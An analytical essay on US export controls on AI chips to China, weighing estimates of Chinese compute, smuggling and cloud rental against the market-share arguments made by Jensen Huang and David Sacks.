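David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, argued in 2025 that the controls fail whether AI takes off quickly or progresses gradually. If it takes off within a few years, policies on chip factories and power stations come too late, because he expected them to matter over the next decade and not before 2028. If it progresses gradually, adding perhaps 1 to 5 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, the technology will spread everywhere before the difference becomes decisive. (An economy that grows 3 points faster for five years ends up about 16 per cent larger, which is a large gain but hardly a decisive military advantage.) He also expected chips to end up with whoever would pay most for them, so a ban would work like a tax.

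Erich Grunewald, who had co-written an early estimate of chip smuggling, replied that Manheim was lumping together policies with different delays. A Chinese company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. Controls on chips therefore start to affect AI systems after roughly one to two years, and sooner if the chips are for inference. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer because they affect chip factories first. Grunewald expected new equipment controls from 2025 to limit chip production in the late 2020s and AI systems around 2030.

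Another participant objected to the choice between short and long timelines. He doubted that China would catch up in chipmaking before 2035, which leaves about a decade in which controls could matter. He also thought controls could matter despite leaks. Sanctions on Russian oil have leaked badly but still forced Russia to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price.

Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 for a year after the October 2022 rule. By these estimates, the rule's full effect should therefore have begun one to two years after the October 2023 correction, in late 2024 or 2025. If the doubts about Chinese chipmaking are right, the effect lasts into the mid-2030s. Chip controls help most if AI becomes important during that period, whether gradually or suddenly. Manheim's point about lateness applies to new measures. A chip rule written in December 2026 would do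 little to Chinese models before the end of 2027, and new equipment controls would do little before the early 2030s. Anyone who expects a decisive change in 2027 therefore has to rely on the rules already in force. The case for any of these controls is much weaker if the change comes after 2035.

Manheim accepted Grunewald's dates and conceded that rented compute is a poorer substitute for owned chips than he had assumed, and that the restrictions on Chinese companies were having an effect. He concluded that export controls on chips probably would matter, but that policies to move chip production probably wouldn't. He still thought the overall question "very much unclear", and he kept one strong objection, that equipment controls that begin to work in 2030 are no use to people who expect the decisive events by then.

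### How much compute China has

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based largely on customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share by ownership is smaller. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and that share had been falling. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

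ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried in spring 2026 to count everything that Chinese companies could use.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

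China's total is about 2.8 million chips, roughly a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A colleague estimated nearly the same number from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. By this count, the rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China, so "ten times" overstates the American lead in usable chips.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents also overstates the US lead in how many agents each country can run. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their processing power is low. But ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise to about 4.1 million.

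Current production favours the United States far more than existing stocks do. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia would make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent at the top of the estimate's range. Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 exceeds the world's total stock at the end of 2025.

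Epoch AI based the estimate on the memory available for each type of Huawei chip, because memory is what Huawei lacks most. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so those controls are only now beginning to hurt. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Huawei also lags behind Nvidia in processors. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Its best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia's newest chips use.

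Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory production for AI chips grows eighteenfold. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. This supports the doubts about China catching up soon, though a forecast to 2030 is weak evidence about 2035. Huawei competes well at connecting large numbers of weak chips into one system, but its data centres can still be much smaller than American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

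By licensing exports, Washington could shrink this gap faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That many chips would also more than double the total in ChinaTalk's count. Actual sales may be far smaller, because the US government reportedly caps licences at 75,000 chips per customer, so forty customers would have to buy their full allowance to reach three million.

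### Smuggling and rental

Heim wrote in 2025 that estimates of smuggling typically ran to tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI used two methods. One adds up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells. Both depend heavily on guesses, particularly about how much smuggling is detected.

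Trade figures also support this. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The largest known failure of the controls involved TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It made about 3 million processor dies for Huawei through a Chinese front company. Heim estimated they were equivalent to about 1 million H100s. Some of the compute that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese was therefore made by TSMC in breach of the controls, and Huawei can't count on getting more that way.

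Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that it is between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies had available to rent. She thinks the lower figure, based on reported deals, is closer to the truth. One such deal, worth $1.2 billion, gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The deal is more than forty times the size at which the November rule now requires a licence.

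The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk had guessed that distance would keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, which now looks wrong. If the new rule holds, China could lose access to what ChinaTalk counts as its largest single source of compute. If it doesn't, controls on selling chips will matter less each year, because rented chips are newer and better.

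### Chinese models and the case of DeepSeek

All this has had little visible effect on the quality of the best Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023 on its index of benchmark results, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a day after its launch in July 2026. A seven-month American lead has some value, but nobody can show how much of that lead the controls caused.

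Heim predicted this pattern, but if Chinese models can be expected to do well under the controls, we need other evidence that the controls matter. Revenue may provide some. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, as we would expect if they can serve far fewer customers. But Chinese companies also have much less money to invest. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $258.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford figures in Futurism, so China might own fewer chips even without the controls. Black-market prices are better evidence that the controls limit China's supply, since smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

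DeepSeek's early 2025 models are a weaker test of the export controls than they seemed. Its engineers used limited hardware very efficiently and showed that a lab can come near the frontier with relatively few chips. But those chips reportedly included 20,000 A100s acquired before the controls, and may have included H800s acquired before the October 2023 rule, so R1 was largely a product of the period before the controls worked properly. Companies with more chips can also adopt DeepSeek's methods.

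DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that chip restrictions are the company's main obstacle, and its later experience supports this. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Chip analysts at SemiAnalysis reported that the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model and that the company still ran most of its inference on Western hardware.

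Chinese hardware may have improved since then. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examined this claim in August 2026. If Huawei and its competitors can now support training at that scale, their remaining problem is making enough chips, which for the next few years depends mostly on memory.

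## The case that controls give away the market

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks American policy sped up the growth of the Chinese chip industry that now competes with his company. He argues that the chip controls shut Nvidia out of China, leave the huge Chinese market to Huawei, and will eventually let Chinese suppliers take customers in other countries too. David Sacks made a similar case while working in the White House.

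Huang has a large commercial interest in this view. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), published that May, he valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said the H20 ban had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales, on top of the charge for unsold stock. He resigned in November 2026 but returned within weeks, and ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) described him in early December as standing firm on selling to China. Sacks made the 2025 statements quoted here as President Trump's AI and crypto czar, a White House advisory post. Fortune (2026) still gave him that title in January 2026.

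### Dependence on Nvidia's software

Developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, to write programs for its chips. They prefer to write for the chips that most people have. Their programs make those chips more useful, so Nvidia sells more of them, which attracts more developers. Huang told Stratechery that this loop is the reason for Nvidia's success. If Nvidia leaves China, he argues, developers there will write for Huawei's chips and Huawei will benefit from the same loop.

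To show what is at stake, he sometimes says that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and sometimes that half of the developers are in China. These claims differ because, by his own account, many Chinese researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where they use whatever chips their employer provides.

In *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, the transcript of a talk at the Washington think tank CSIS on 3 December 2025, Huang predicted that Chinese engineers would "go build their own complete stack", meaning chips, software and models, and export it as fast as they could. He cited 5G as a precedent, saying that other countries' policies isolated Huawei, so it grew by serving a billion phone users at home and then sold its equipment across China's Belt and Road countries. Sacks uses the same precedent and judges the AI race by market share.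 In his view, America will have won if its technology has, say, 80 per cent of the world market in five years.

Huang told CSIS that competing around the world also funds Nvidia's research and development. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) pointed out that the White House undercut this part of its own case by taking a share of export sales, which leaves chipmakers with less money to spend.

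It is unclear how hard it is to leave CUDA. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. China bought Teslas and iPhones for years, and Chinese companies still built successful rivals. Huang answered that moving a model to other chips takes a lot of work and makes it run less well. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips, which delayed its next model, supports him. But five very large companies provide about 60 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, by Patel's figure, and companies of that size can afford to write their own low-level software. Alibaba and ByteDance probably can too. Smaller users abroad are likely to be more dependent, because they download an open model and run it on the chips it suits best. Huang therefore said it would be a "horrible outcome" if a DeepSeek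 model came out on Huawei's chips first.

Nvidia's lost sales also overstate how many Chinese developers have left its software. By ChinaTalk's count from spring 2026, about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies came from foreign chips they had bought, smuggled or rented, most of them presumably Nvidia's. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China.

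### The forecasts behind the argument

In June 2025 Sacks accepted that national security required some export controls (Nextgov, *Trump’s AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation*, 2025). A month later, when the government reopened H20 sales, he said the sales would weaken Huawei's efforts to gain global market share (Bloomberg, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). He called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and opposed selling China the best chips (Lowe, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025).

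On 9 August, Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) covered the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it in full. He said the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar benchmark scores and companies kept overtaking each other, which he thought should be impossible during a take-off. He added that "this could change".

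The post supports his case for exports, though it doesn't mention them. If nobody can pull far ahead, selling China an older chip is a modest risk that may be worth taking to win business from Huawei. The sale is much harder to defend if the leading model can improve itself, because an older chip also adds to the compute available for self-improvement.

Sacks's evidence was weak for this purpose. The five companies he had in mind were all American and could all buy advanced chips freely, so their closeness is little guide to a contest with a country that has far fewer chips. Companies can also overtake each other for years before AI does enough of the research for a take-off to begin. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Sacks allowed for that sort of change, but it is still far from one model leaving the rest behind.

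Huang gives no date for superintelligence and dislikes the subject. He told CSIS that people should stop describing AI as if it were in a science-fiction film. He compared AI to electricity, which he said Britain invented and America applied faster. When Patel spoke of "these few critical years", Huang asked "What is the critical year you're talking about?" and called it "childish" to think that America would lose everything if China got any compute at all. His comparison with electricity is also a forecast, since it implies that AI will spread slowly. If it does, a supplier has decades to profit from a large market share, and a rival's extra year of compute matters little.

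He also argues that China already has enough compute. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity and that China had plenty of the same kind. With its abundant electricity, China could also connect more chips to make up for weaker ones. If this is right, the controls withhold nothing important, even if AI progress is fast.

But electricity can't replace chips that nobody has made, and Epoch AI expected Huawei's output in 2026 to be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to win the Chinese market and yet make no difference to what China could do. Huang said they were better because they were easier to program, but that still lets a lab train a better model sooner. Huang also said the United States had 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, while Epoch AI's figures put it at about seven times China's.

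### If superintelligence is a long way off

Other critics of the controls state their forecast openly. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, contrasts a scenario where transformative AI arrives within two or three years with one where it takes ten or more. In the slower scenario, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls mainly cost American companies revenue and push China to build faster. The brief cites Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, for the view that the controls create competition in an industry America dominates. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects China to win in the long run because of the restrictions, unless AI "does something in the short-term".

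Thompson would drop the controls on chips and tighten those on the machines that make them. He doubts that SMIC can get much further until a Chinese company develops extreme ultraviolet lithography, and he told Huang that machines are easier to track than chips. On a long timeline this is the most coherent version of the market-share argument, because the equipment controls would slow the competitor that chip sales are supposed to hold back. Thompson also worries about Taiwan, a concern that doesn't rely on any forecast of AI progress. If China depends on chips from TSMC, it would lose them in a war there, so cutting it off removes one reason for restraint.

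Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (26 February 2026) argues that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that the leading models have become hard to tell apart. If so, strict controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market. The commentary accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and needed chips that only America had, because a delay of a few years could then have brought a permanent advantage.

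Later results contradict the claim about a wall. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 came out a month after the commentary. Humans could solve all of its environments, and the ARC Prize Foundation reported that frontier models scored under 1 per cent. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 70 per cent on the standard setup, and Astra had scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

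The commentary doubted scaling by making models larger, and some of these gains may have come from other methods. For export policy, how the gains were made matters less than what the models can do. High scores on tests with clear answers don't show that superintelligence is near, but the claim that AI has stalled can no longer justify chip sales.

The conditional argument could still be right, because strict controls may well do more harm than good if superintelligence is far off. But the commentary doesn't establish this. Even if a nearby superintelligence would justify the controls, something else might too, such as Heim's point about how many AI agents a country can run. The commentary relies on Sullivan and Feldman, but it assumes that superintelligence would be hard to copy. They treat that as a separate question, and they would keep the controls in at least one world without superintelligence.

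Brookings has better evidence on substitutes. It reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips and charges much less for it than American companies charge for comparable models. If Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's in large numbers, the controls cost American companies sales and achieve little, however soon advanced AI arrives. That depends on how many chips Chinese factories make, and very little on how fast AI improves.

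### What Beijing did when Washington allowed sales

Washington has reopened the Chinese market twice. It promised licences for the H20 in July 2025, but Axios reported that by mid-September Beijing had told its big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks, had argued that American sales would take revenue from Huawei and slow its technology. Axios suggested that Beijing might have taken this argument seriously. In October Huang told an audience, "We went from 95% market share to 0%" (Fortune, 2025).

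Trump allowed H200 sales that December. By then Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), which found in June that Huawei and other Chinese companies were overtaking Nvidia in China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. It also reports that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong would have added about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute.

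On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that the government had issued new export rules the day before.

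| Period | Nvidia's licensed or permitted AI chip business in China |
|---|---|
| Before the controls | About 95 per cent of the market, by Huang's account |
| Spring 2025 | $5.5 billion write-off on the H20 |
| October 2025 | No market share, by Huang's account |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion of Hopper sales |
| From 17 November 2026 | No Hopper shipments, and none in the company's forecast |

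At that quarter's pace, Hopper sales would have totaled just under $10 billion a year, about a fifth of the market Huang described in 2025. Chinese companies wanted more. An eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion.

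Huang is right that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia, but the Chinese government decides how much they can buy. Greater dependence on American chips gives Beijing more reason to keep them out. It can admit some H200s for training and favour Chinese chips for inference, so that Chinese labs get compute they need while Huawei's market stays protected.

There is no sign that either reopening slowed Huawei. Huang told Patel in April 2026 that Huawei had just had the best year in its history. But Beijing let in very few of the chips, so this is a poor test of whether large sales would slow the company.

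### Scarce chips and China's earlier plans

Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei most if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell. But Chinese companies are paying three times as much for servers, so Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes, and a memory shortage limits its output. More H200s might lower Huawei's prices and give developers less reason to learn its software, but they would take few orders from Huawei soon. The shortage also makes the 5G precedent less worrying for now, because Huawei has little left to export while it can't meet demand in China.

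Nvidia can't meet demand either. Huang told Patel that demand exceeded supply around the world, so a chip sold to China is often one that another customer would have bought, and the Chinese sale then adds little to Nvidia's research budget. The $2.4 billion was also only about 4 per cent of the $60 billion in quarterly revenue that Patel mentioned. This objection is weaker for older chips that other customers no longer want, and the shortage may not last, since Huang expects no bottleneck to persist for more than two or three years. ICLE cites SemiAnalysis's finding that American makers of chipmaking equipment replaced their lost business with customers outside China within a few quarters.

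China also wanted its own advanced chips before October 2022. ICLE cites Gregory Allen of CSIS, who found that SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 and perhaps a year earlier. The controls then held SMIC's output of these chips to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, though it had planned for hundreds of thousands.

Even so, the controls may have made China try harder to make its own chips. Huang said in December 2025 that China's chip industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere was growing by 20 to 30 per cent. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) predicted that new American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips, though Global Times is a state newspaper and has reason to publish that view. The controls have given Huawei customers but denied its suppliers machines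 and memory, and so far the shortages have probably affected Huawei's output more than the extra demand has.

### How long dependence takes to pay off

Huang says Nvidia had 25 years to build its software ecosystem. He expects the harm from leaving China to become clear "in a few years time", and Sacks's market-share test is five years away. Chips sold to China would improve its models much sooner, within one to two and a half years by Grunewald's estimate. If AI becomes decisive by 2028, the United States would suffer the harm from selling chips before it got most of the benefit. The benefit would have time to arrive if nothing decisive happened until the late 2030s.

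Huang rejects this reasoning. If the next few years are critical, he told Patel, then the world's models should run on American technology during those years. Patel asked how that would stop a Chinese lab from launching cyberattacks with Nvidia chips, and Huang conceded that there was "no guarantee either way". Washington could threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but China would keep the ones it had. Withholding new chips would take a year or more to hurt China, so the threat would be of little use in a two-year contest.

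Slow progress would help the market-share argument but wouldn't be enough, because Beijing would also have to let Chinese companies stay dependent on Nvidia. The feared loss of other markets would also require Huawei's chips to attract customers abroad. Patel pointed out that 7-nanometre Chinese chips might then have to compete with 1.6-nanometre ones from Nvidia. Huang replied that transistors matter less than people think, because they improved by about 75 per cent between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations while overall performance rose fiftyfold. But the rest of that gain came from Nvidia's designs and software, which Huawei would also have to match.
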